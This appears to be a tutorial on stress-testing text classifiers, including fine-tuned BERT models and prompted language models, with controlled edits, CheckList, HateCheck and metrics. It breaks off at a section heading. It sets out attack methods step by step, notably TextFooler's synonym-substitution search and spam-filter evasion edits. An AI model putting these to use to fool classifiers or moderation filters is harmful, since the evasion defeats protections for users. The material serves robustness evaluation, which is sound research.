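# Adversarial evaluation of text classifiers by controlled text perturbation

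## What a perturbation test of a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and output the most probable one. A perturbation test checks how that output responds to a known change in the text. The tester runs the classifier on the original text, edits the text, runs the classifier on the edited version, and compares both predictions with the correct label.

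Perturbation tests are useful because ordinary test accuracy can be misleading. Developers usually hold back part of a data set for testing, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that this part often has the same biases as the training data. A classifier that relies on an accidental cue can therefore score well on both. Editing the text to remove or disturb the cue may show that the classifier relies on it.

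### Three tasks, two kinds of classifier

Sentiment analysis is the simplest of the three tasks that most of the examples here come from. The classifier gets a text, such as a film review, and labels it positive, negative or, in some versions, neutral.

Stance detection involves a text and a *target*: the person, claim or story towards which the text expresses a stance. The usual labels are favour, against and neutral. Stance can part company with tone. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone and supportive of the policy. The right label can also change while the text stays the same, since a post that praises one candidate may count as a post against her rival. (Researchers who study attacks often write "target model" for the classifier under test. *Attacked model* is a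 safer name, because it leaves "target" free for stance.)

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the hypothesis as true given the premise (entailment), false given the premise (contradiction), or neither (neutral). *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) includes the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" with the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent". The label is entailment because anyone who accepts the premise will accept the hypothesis.

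Developers build classifiers for these tasks in two main ways. They can *fine-tune* a pretrained language model such as BERT by training it further on texts that people have labelled for the task. Or they can *prompt* a large language model with instructions, label definitions and the text, and read off the answer. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, compared the two approaches by replacing the predictors of 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question about a text. With a prompt and no labelled examples, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. It fell well short on the stance data set EZ-STANCE, where its macro-F1 (a score averaged over the labels) was 60.7 against the published method's 81.2, and on the inference data set INLI, where its accuracy was 76.8% against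 92.4%.

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that most prompted models equalled or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment, but most trailed it on topic and genre. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models are one to two orders of magnitude cheaper and faster than prompted ones. Both kinds are therefore in use, and a perturbation test works on either because it requires only inputs and outputs. With a prompted model, the tester keeps the instructions fixed and edits only the text to be classified.

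### Edits that keep the label and edits that change it

A perturbation is a change to an existing text. The term *adversarial example* is broader and also covers inputs written from scratch to fool a model, according to *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the open-source attack library TextAttack. A perturbed text always has an original to compare it with, so if the classifier gets the original right and the edited version wrong, the edit caused the error. This assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer for the same text, which a prompted model with random sampling may not do.

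The tester also has to know what label the edited text should have. A *label-preserving* edit leaves the correct label unchanged, so a good classifier should not change its prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names, such as "Cuba" and "Canada", in tweets about airlines, reasoning that the place makes no difference to whether the customer is happy. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of these cases in 2019. Because the tester only compares two predictions, the original texts do not need correct labels, and the failure rate measures how often predictions change, which is not quite the same as how often they are wrong.

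A *label-changing* edit should change the classifier's answer, or at least push it in a known direction. When Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases such as "You are lame." to the tweets, they required only that the sentiment score not rise by more than 0.1, and the Google service still failed 34.6% of the time. Naik and colleagues made a stricter test for NLI by pairing a sentence with a copy that had one word replaced by an antonym, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", so that the correct label was contradiction. Five of the six models they tested got fewer than 20% of these pairs right, compared with 33% for random guessing, mostly because the models predicted entailment for sentences that shared nearly all their words.

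The two sorts of edit catch opposite faults. A classifier that ignored its input and always answered "positive" would pass every label-preserving test perfectly.

Whether an edit preserves the correct label depends on the task as well as the words. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the premise "a kid with red hat is running" entails the hypothesis "a kid is running". Replacing "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis changes the correct label to neutral, since the kid might be a boy. The same swap in a film review would not change the sentiment. Even a typo can change the meaning. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025) notes that dropping one diacritical mark turns the Polish word for "angle" into the word for "executioner". Human readers have to judge such cases, and if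 they would label the edited text differently, a changed prediction is not evidence of a fault in the classifier.

### Controlled edits and search attacks

In a *controlled edit*, the tester changes every test text by one fixed rule, chosen to test one suspected weakness. Naik and colleagues first read through errors made by the best NLI model of its type at the time, and attributed 13% of them to words like "no" and "not", which seemed to push the model towards "contradiction". They then added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in a standard development set. The added statement is always true, so it doesn't change the relation between premise and hypothesis, but accuracy fell from 74.2% to 39.5%.

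A controlled edit tests whether a particular cue affects a particular classifier's answers, on average over the test texts. The result may still need interpretation. Naik and colleagues found that the extra errors in their test were mostly wrong "neutral" answers, not wrong "contradiction" answers, and concluded that the additional words had a stronger effect than the negation.

A *search attack* tries many edits of one text until the classifier gets it wrong. TextFooler, introduced by Jin and colleagues, replaces influential words with near-synonyms and checks the classifier's response as it goes. One negative film review read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier changed its label to positive. Over a sample of such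 reviews, the attack queried the classifier an average of 126 times per review and lowered its accuracy from 80.7% to 3.1%.

That figure shows whether any of the edits the attack may make causes a failure, not what a typical synonym swap would do. When Jin and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier on the same kind of review, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. It fell only to 68.3% when they picked the words to replace at random, keeping the rest of the procedure and the share of changed words the same. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret because the attack has tried only some of the permitted edits.

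Some tests fall between the two families. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a small model, found the words that mattered most to it, applied typos and other fixed kinds of edits to those words, and tested three larger prompted models on the edited texts. They targeted specific words but did not search for failures of the larger models.

An attacker's options also depend on their access to the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a *white-box* attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it texts and read the predictions. TextFooler is a black-box attack, but it needs the classifier's confidence scores as well as its labels. A service can limit that information. Jev, for instance, rounds its probabilities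 to two decimals, which would hide the smallest shifts from an attacker.

### Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

Two numbers summarise most search attacks. Let N be the number of test texts, C the number that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, and S the number of those C texts that the attack turns into errors. Then:

attack success rate = S / C

accuracy under attack = (C − S) / N

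Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 texts right and an attack flips 45 of the 90. The attack success rate is 45/90, or 50%, and the accuracy under attack is (90 − 45)/100, or 45%. A weaker classifier that starts with 60 correct answers and loses 15 of them also ends at 45%, but the attack success rate is 15/60, or 25%. Neither number gives the full result, so it is best to have both along with the original accuracy.

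The denominator of the success rate needs checking in every paper. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, define the rate twice, once dividing by all the test texts and once by only those the classifier originally got right. In their test on film-review sentiment, BERT classified 48 of 100 texts correctly, and TextFooler flipped 45 of those 48 answers. They report a success rate of 93.75%, which follows the second definition; the first would give 45%. The original accuracy also matters, because 48% is about what random guessing would achieve on a task with two labels, and it is not clear what it means to fool a classifier performing at chance.

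When a paper reports accuracy before and after the attack, a reader can often work out the denominator of the success rate. Jin and colleagues report a 95.8% success rate against an NLI model whose accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%. The drop is 80.8 points, and 80.8/84.3 is 95.8%, so they divided by the number of items the model originally classified correctly.

### Edits that repair errors

A search attack normally skips texts that the classifier already gets wrong, as TextAttack does, so accuracy can only stay level or fall. A controlled edit goes into every text, including those, and it can turn an error into a correct answer. Take the classifier with 90 correct answers again, and suppose a controlled edit produces these counts:

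| | Correct after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the edit | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong before the edit | 6 | 4 |

Accuracy on the edited texts is 76%, a drop of 14 points. The classifier went from correct to wrong on 20 texts and from wrong to correct on 6. These 26 texts, each paired with its edited version, are called *discordant pairs*. The drop in accuracy is the difference between the two counts divided by the total number of texts.

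A perturbation can repair items without making the classifier any better at the task. For example, an added phrase that pushes predictions towards "neutral" will break some entailment items and repair some neutral items that the classifier had previously labelled entailment.

This is why the formulas for search attacks fit controlled edits badly. In the example, the attack success rate is 20/90, or about 22%, and (C − S)/N gives 70%, but the classifier's actual accuracy on the edited texts is 76%. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report attack success rates for their fixed edits with the originally correct items as the denominator, so these rates exclude any repairs.

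### F1 and macro-F1

Accuracy depends little on how well a classifier handles a rare label, so some papers, especially on stance, report *F1* instead. For one label, precision is the share of texts given that label that were labeled correctly, and recall is the share of texts that should have the label that receive it. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *Macro-F1* is normally the plain average of the F1 scores of all the labels, which gives a rare label as much weight as a common one.

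A second formula is also called macro F1. It averages precision and recall over the labels first and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they recommend the plain average of the per-label F1 scores. The choice matters especially for perturbation tests, because an edit may push many predictions towards one label, and one score can then rise while the other falls. In one of their examples, a bias towards one label raised the second version from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered the plain average from 0.49 to 0.48.

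### An observed drop and a claim of fragility

The statement "Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 39.5% when the testers appended a fixed phrase to every hypothesis" describes an observed drop for one classifier, one set of texts and one edit. *General fragility* is a much broader claim, that a classifier fails under many kinds of small changes beyond those tested. Researchers often write in these broader terms. For example, *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) opens with the claims that language models often do worse on noisy real-world data and that even small, irrelevant changes can make classifiers err.

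The same gap exists for good results. Gidatkar and colleagues credit RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with "remarkable resilience" because of a 0% attack success rate, but their detailed results for that test list seven attacks. An attack that succeeds 35% of the time would still fail seven times in a row in about one test out of twenty.

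## Designing edits that test one suspected weakness

A controlled edit starts from a guess about what a classifier relies on, and the classifier's own mistakes are a good source of guesses. Naik and colleagues took theirs from the errors of NB, a model that Nie and Bansal built for MultiNLI, a large English inference data set. MultiNLI has a "matched" development set, with the same genres of text as the training data, and a "mismatched" one with other genres. The MultiNLI stress-test figures below are for the matched set.

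In a sample of 100 items that NB had got wrong, the researchers attributed 29% of the errors to word overlap and 13% to negation words. NB tended to answer "entailment" when the two sentences shared many words, even if they were unrelated, and "neutral" when they shared few. Missing real-world knowledge accounted for 12%, and antonyms, numbers, long premises and bad grammar for 3% to 5% each. Another 6% were unclear even to people, and the researchers found no cause for 26%.

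These percentages are rough. With 13 cases out of 100, the true share could be from about 8% to 21%, and deciding why a classifier made a mistake takes judgement. A sample of errors also leaves out the items the classifier got right. If NB correctly classified many other items containing "not", the word may have had little to do with the 13 errors.

Training data can also suggest weaknesses to test. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses of MultiNLI. It got 54.3% right, when guessing would give about 33%. Earlier work that they cite found that "no", "not" and "never" were the strongest cues, and that they pointed to contradiction. A model trained on such data could easily learn to answer "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "not", and an edit can test whether it has.

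### Writing the rule

The tester now needs a rule that adds "not" without changing the correct label. Simply negating the hypothesis won't do, because it changes what the hypothesis claims. Naik and colleagues used tautologies, statements that are true in every possible situation. If h is the hypothesis and T a tautology, then "h and T" is true in exactly the situations where h is true:

h ∧ T ≡ h

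Adding a tautology T to the hypothesis h does not change the label. If the premise guarantees h, it also guarantees "h and T", so the label stays entailment. If the premise rules out h or leaves it open, the same holds for "h and T". This reasoning also applies to a tautology added to the end of the premise.

Three tests each add a phrase to target one suspected weakness. The negation test adds "and false is not true". The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which brings in words that the premise lacks. The length test adds the same phrase five times to the end of every premise.

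If an edit follows a rule that doesn't require reading the items, the tester can apply it to the whole data set, including items where they expect no effect. A tester who picks items by hand may favor those where the edit works.

Other rules are less certain to produce the intended label. When the same researchers swapped a word for its antonym to create contradictions, at least two of three annotators agreed with the label on only 86 of 100 sampled examples. In one failure, the swap replaced the final "yes" in "They can change the tone of people's voice yes" with "no", which hardly contradicts the original.

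The tautology argument covers only logic, and a reader may still be confused by a sentence saying that a country's history "has been turbulent and false is not true". Three annotators therefore labelled edited pairs. Their labels agreed with the original ones 91% of the time for the overlap test and 85% for the length test, which is about the usual level of agreement for MultiNLI. The negation test, which has the strangest phrase of the three, lacks such a figure. However, confusion would have to be far more common there than in the length test to explain a drop of nearly 35 points.

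The exact wording of a rule also matters, including where the full stop goes. *perturber* (2026) presents a software service with 68 standard text edits, built because researchers keep writing slightly different versions of the same edit, which makes their results hard to compare. Its developers also measured how well each edit preserved meaning and found two defects in their code by doing so.

### Predicting which labels should suffer

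Before running the test, it helps to write down which errors the suspected weakness would cause. If "not" pushes a model towards "contradiction", entailment and neutral items should turn into wrong "contradiction" answers, while accuracy on contradiction items should stay the same or improve. If the problem is instead that the added words reduce the overlap between the sentences, the wrong answers should be "neutral", and accuracy on neutral items should improve. Overall accuracy should fall in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

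In the negation test, the errors that increased were wrong "neutral" answers, which fits the second guess. The overlap test of Naik and colleagues gave a similar result, though less clearly for NB than for other models. Wrong "neutral" answers rose from 35% to 86% of all errors for the InferSent model, but only from 33% to 43% for NB. NB's accuracy fell by 27 points in that test, and wrong "neutral" answers made up only about half of the extra errors.

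An edit can also do more than the overall accuracy suggests. Rodríguez, Perez and Manrique (2025), in *ESNLIR*, translated the phrases into Spanish and tried them on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. Their data set has four equally common labels. The negation phrase lowered overall accuracy only from 67.6% to 63.9%, but the labels moved in different directions:

| Correct label | Original accuracy (%) | With "y verdadero es verdadero" | With "y falso no es verdadero" |
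|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | 66.4 | 62.4 | 58.0 |
| Entailment | 67.6 | 63.7 | 57.5 |
| Neutral | 69.5 | 71.9 | 74.4 |
| Reasoning | 66.7 | 66.5 | 65.6 |

The contrasting items lost more than 8 points and the neutral items gained 5. If the model treated "no" as a sign of contrast, the contrasting items should not have lost points. One likely reason for the result is that the neutral pairs in this data set are mostly unrelated sentences from different paragraphs, so adding an irrelevant phrase makes any pair look more like a neutral one.

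The same edit can also bias different models toward different labels. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran the English tests on BERT and two later models of the same family, XLNet and RoBERTa. With the negation phrase, more than 90% of the errors of BERT and XLNet were entailment items labelled "neutral". RoBERTa mostly labelled neutral items "entailment" instead, both with the negation phrase and with "and true is true". Lower word overlap should not have that effect, so RoBERTa's errors need a different explanation.

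### Adding a control edit

A *control edit* matches the edit under test in length, position and oddness but lacks the suspected feature. The overlap phrase can do this job for the negation phrase, since both are odd little tautologies at the end of the hypothesis and only one contains "not". For NB the sums are:

- total drop with "and false is not true": 74.2 − 39.5 = 34.7 points
- drop with "and true is true": 74.2 − 47.2 = 27.0 points
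- further drop with the negation phrase: 47.2 − 39.5 = 7.7 points

More than three quarters of the drop occurred without any negation word, so someone who ran only the negation test would probably have attributed the whole drop to "not".

The same subtraction works for the other models. In the table below, CBOW is a simple baseline from Naik and colleagues that adds up word representations and ignores word order. The last three rows use results from Aspillaga and colleagues.

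| Model | Original accuracy (%) | With "and true is true" | With "and false is not true" | Drop without negation | Further drop with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NB | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 27.0 | 7.7 |
| CBOW | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 24.8 | 3.9 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 25.7 | 5.3 |

Aspillaga and colleagues concluded that their three models are vulnerable to attacks that use strong negation words. The table fits that conclusion poorly, at least for BERT and RoBERTa, which lost most of their accuracy to a phrase without negation.

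The main problem with this control is that its designers meant it to test word overlap, so it isn't a neutral addition. The 27 points show that most of NB's drop doesn't require a negation word, but not what an arbitrary added phrase would do.

The two phrases also differ in more than "not". One has five words and the other four, and "false" is itself a negative word, so some of the 7.7 points could come from "false" or from the extra length. Subtracting also assumes that the two effects add up. If the classifier already gets an item wrong with "and true is true", negation can't add another error on that item, so 7.7 points may understate the effect negation would have alone.

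A closer match might be "and ice is not steam" paired with "and ice is frozen water". Both are true by definition, have five words and sound equally out of place. With ten or twenty such pairs, no single word could determine the result.

The effect of an added phrase depends heavily on its position. When Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" once to the hypothesis, XLNet's accuracy fell by 18 points, but adding it five times to the premise lowered it by only 2. Accuracy rose as they added more copies to the hypothesis, and with several copies it almost returned to its original level. If low word overlap were the whole problem, more copies should have lowered accuracy further. A control with the wrong position or number of repetitions could therefore be badly misleading.

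### Controls for prompted language models

Tautologies work as a control for inference tasks, but most tasks need a different one. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) proposes paraphrases. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. It changed its answer 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased one sentence of each question, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of sensitivity to gender.

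A control paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit being tested. On one yes/no question about patient care, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), and 14% when they altered 60%. Comparing a light edit with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the edit look harmless. Yang and colleagues had a language model write paraphrases that changed nearly the same share of tokens as the edit. As a second control, they added an irrelevant sentence at the start, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

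They then revisited an earlier study of medical triage, in which two Llama models answered yes/no questions about 100 patient descriptions. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the wording more uncertain or more colourful. Of 120 comparisons with matched paraphrases, 5 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and all 5 involved colourful wording and the smaller model.

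To check whether the method could detect an effect, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more often than with paraphrases, so the method can detect a strong effect. It could still miss a modest one with only 100 descriptions, and if some paraphrases changed the meaning, the control was too strict. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as "no different from a paraphrase", which is a weaker claim than "no effect".

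Some effects remain after the paraphrase control. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B, another language model, whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and paraphrasing did not explain the shift. Yet the gender swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did, because the model was usually too confident for such a small shift to flip it. A tester who looked only at the labels could easily have dismissed the bias.

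### CheckList

Each edit tests one suspected weakness, and a developer will usually have many to test. Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList method organises these suspected weaknesses in a grid, with abilities such as handling negation, names or typos as rows and three types of test as columns.

Two of the test types use perturbations, and the researchers applied both to the airline tweets. Swapping the place names was an *invariance test*, which they counted as failed only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. This threshold leaves out texts that were already borderline. Adding "You are lame." was a *directional expectation test*.

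A *minimum functionality test* is a set of short, easy texts with known labels. Testers can write the texts from scratch or fill in a template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", which yields sentences like "I didn't love the food." Google's sentiment service failed 76.4% of the cases from that template. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the Google, Microsoft and Amazon services each failed at least 90% of the time.

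Texts written from scratch have no originals to compare them with, so other tests have to serve as controls. One CheckList test contains neutral sentences with a negation, such as "This aircraft is not private." BERT failed 98.4% of these, but it also failed 94.6% of neutral sentences without a negation, such as "That is a private aircraft." The researchers had trained it only on positive and negative reviews, so it was bad at neutral sentences in general. Amazon's service failed 74.2% of the negated sentences and only 4.8% of the plain ones, so negation is a much better explanation for its failures than for BERT's.

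The grid also seems to help people think of tests. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who had the list of abilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) adapts the perturbations for language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

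### Contrast sets and HateCheck

Gardner and colleagues proposed *contrast sets* in 2020. Experts edit a small part of an existing test item by hand so that the correct label changes. In a film review, for instance, "It runs for three hours and I wanted more" could become "It runs for three hours and I wanted out." A tester can require the classifier to get both versions right, which it can't do by relying only on the words they share.

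An expert writes each edit in a contrast set for one particular text, so the result usually reads better than a sentence with a tautology added, but it takes more work. The edits follow no fixed rule and may differ in many ways, which makes it harder to trace a low score to one cause.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) combines this idea with CheckList to test hate speech detectors. Many of the suspected weaknesses came from interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Several complained that detectors flag people for quoting hateful posts to condemn them. The suite has 18 tests with hateful texts and 11 with non-hateful ones, each of which differs minimally from a hateful text. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Five annotators labelled every case, and the researchers removed 173 of the 3,901 cases because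 the annotators disagreed about them or about others from the same template.

Perspective, Google Jigsaw's moderation service, correctly flagged 98.6% of plain statements of hatred. It got only 3.8% right on non-hateful sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die." One of the fine-tuned BERT models did nearly as badly on those sentences, with 12.8%. The rest of the suite suggests that the causes were different:

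| Test | Correct label | BERT (%) | Perspective (%) | SiftNinja (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement of hatred | Hateful | 88.6 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Negated hateful statement | Non-hateful | 12.8 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Neutral statement that names a group | Non-hateful | 20.6 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Quotation that condemns hate | Non-hateful | 26.6 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

BERT flagged most neutral sentences like "We are a group of [group]", so naming the group was often enough to trigger it. Perspective handled those sentences well, so its errors on negated sentences were probably triggered by the negated phrase itself. SiftNinja, another commercial service, scores very well on negation because it labels almost everything non-hateful.

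A good score needs the same caution. Röttger and colleagues point out that passing a test shows only that one particular weakness is absent.

Test suites like this don't transfer automatically to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out the tests for reclaimed slurs and for innocent words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

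HateCheck works on prompted language models too. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports results for Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5, prompted with various definitions of hate speech and no examples. All three did worst on quotations that condemn hate, with error rates of 94%, 77% and 85% respectively. Llama-3 got 37% of the negated hateful statements wrong, compared with 87% for the BERT model in the table. So this newer kind of classifier had partly overcome the weakness on negation, but was no better and possibly worse on quotations. These three models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their error rates may not apply to those models.

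### Removing a cue instead of adding one

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis turned the usual logic around in November 2026. They deleted words that people need, such as all the nouns, and checked whether classifiers could still find the right label. Here the suspicious result is a small drop. To compare classifiers of different strength, they calculated how much of the performance above chance was left:

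R = 100 × (accuracy after the edit − chance) / (accuracy before the edit − chance)

Seven language models and a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which all answered directly, kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI without nouns, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, had a smaller gap between the two datasets, keeping 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI.

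The researchers suspected that models could predict MultiNLI labels from function words like "not". The models might also have memorised the data set, so the researchers prepared new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. They had some hypotheses written in the style of MultiNLI and others written without its best-known label cues. If the models relied on function words, removing nouns should reduce accuracy less on the MultiNLI-style items than on the others, and removing the function words should eliminate that advantage.

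Both things happened. Without nouns, the eight language models kept 50% to 75% on the MultiNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on the others. With only nouns and verbs left, the order reversed in all seven models tested, with the models keeping 42% to 59% on the MultiNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the others. Since both tests used the same models and items, the reversal is hard to explain by a general difficulty with broken sentences. However, there were only 316 such items, most had a single annotator, and the hypotheses without giveaways were also longer.

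The study also shows why it is useful to check the distribution of answers. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI items, up from 52%. By raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then subtracted each label's average score across the edited items before picking the highest-scoring label, which removes a constant lean towards one answer. The share of above-chance performance kept rose to 49%. A good part of the apparent damage was therefore a shift towards one label, and the model still had information that distinguished the items.

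### Edits with little effect

Some controlled edits barely change the text. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to separate spam text messages from ordinary ones. The model classified 98.75% of 558 test messages correctly. They then disguised a small set of spam messages step by step, first swapping characters ("netw0rk cust0mer"), then adding extra spaces, and finally adding a polite "Thanks for your time."

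In the examples they show, these edits got no spam message past the filter. The filter had initially missed one spam message, giving it a spam probability near 0, but swapping characters raised that to nearly 1, perhaps because odd spelling is typical of spam.

This is weak evidence that the filter is robust, because Hummel and colleagues show only a handful of messages and give no totals. They could easily have edited all 66 spam messages that the filter correctly caught in the test set. If none of the 66 had got through, the true rate at which similar messages get through after these edits would probably be below about 4.5%. The researchers also chose not to search for edits that work, which a spammer would do.

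## Attacks that search for a misclassified rewrite

Most search attacks, including TextFooler, share parts. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 16 of them in *TextAttack* from four kinds of component, which users of the TextAttack library can combine freely.

| Component | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | A text | A score, and whether the attack has succeeded |
| Transformation | A text | A list of edited versions |
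| Constraint | The current text and the edited versions | Yes or no for each version |
| Search method | The goal function's result for the original text | The goal function's result for the final text |

The search method runs the attack. At each step, it receives the edited versions from the transformation that satisfy every constraint, and passes some or all of them to the goal function. The goal function queries the attacked model, so the user sets the query budget there. One example in TextAttack's documentation allows 10,000 queries. The usual goal is any wrong label, but an attack can also target a particular one, such as "business" for a sports story.

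### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler dates from 2019 and its published results are now history, since they concern the classifiers of that time. Researchers still use the method, though, and many other attacks resemble it. Morris and colleagues show it on a five-word film review, "Perfect performance by the actor", which a BERT classifier labelled positive with 99% confidence. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues goes like this:

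1. Get the classifier's scores for the original text. If the label is already wrong, skip the text.
2. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct label falls. This is the word's importance.
3. Sort the words by importance and drop function words such as "the".
4. Take the most important word left. Find up to 50 words whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.
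5. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
6. Put each remaining candidate into the text. Discard it if a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers, rates the new version as too dissimilar.
7. Query the classifier on every version that is left. If any of them gets a wrong label, return the one most similar to the original and stop.
8. Otherwise keep the version with the lowest score for the correct label, if that is lower than before, and return to step 4 with the next word. If no words are left, the attack has failed.

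If F is the score of the correct label and X the text, the importance of a word w in step 2 is:

importance(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance. With two labels whose scores sum to 1, this doubles the importance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that deleting "Perfect" from the review lowers the positive score from 0.99 to 0.70, while deleting any other word leaves it above 0.95. "Perfect" then has an importance of 0.29, the highest of any word, so TextFooler tries to replace it first. In the published example, the attack replaced it with "Spotless", and the classifier labelled "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence. The attack stopped after one word because the label had flipped. If the positive score had only fallen to 0.80, TextFooler would have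 kept "Spotless" and moved on to the next word.

For this review the attack needs at most 156 queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and up to 50 for each of the three content words. The search is *greedy*, meaning it takes the best replacement at each step and never changes an earlier one.

### Where the near-synonyms come from

Most word embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and antonyms appear in much the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "hot" and "cold", which both fit into "the water is ...". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* that the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". An attack that used these neighbours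 as synonyms could reverse the meaning of a text.

Mrkšić and colleagues corrected the embeddings with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. They defined the distance d between two words as 1 minus their cosine similarity, and then adjusted all the embeddings to make the weighted sum of three penalties as small as possible:

- for each listed pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which disappears once the two embeddings are at least at right angles
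- for each listed pair of synonyms, d itself
- for words that were close together originally, any increase in their distance.

After this *counter-fitting*, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, so antonyms are no longer much of a problem there. The correction depends on the word lists. It also corrected some pairs that were not on them, but "groom" and "bride" still came out as far too similar, as did "dinner" and "breakfast". Some near neighbours were still not synonyms, such as "London" and "BBC" for "British".

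Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, counted how many candidates were real synonyms. They took words that TextFooler had replaced in news stories, collected 30 candidates for each from three sources, and sorted them with WordNet, a lexical database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. Two of the sources use BERT, which can guess a word from the surrounding text. These are the average numbers out of 30:

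| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the "other words", and WordNet is a strict standard, so some of these words are probably usable replacements. Even so, the method produces one confirmed synonym in the right sense for every four or five words it looks up, so it relies heavily on its constraints.

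Taking candidates straight from WordNet, as the 2019 attack PWWS does, doesn't solve the problem. Chiang and Lee also examined PWWS and found that about 75% of 26,600 replacements were synonyms in the wrong sense. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend", but not in "I highly recommend it". They used software to decide which sense each word had, so the percentage is approximate.

### What the constraints miss

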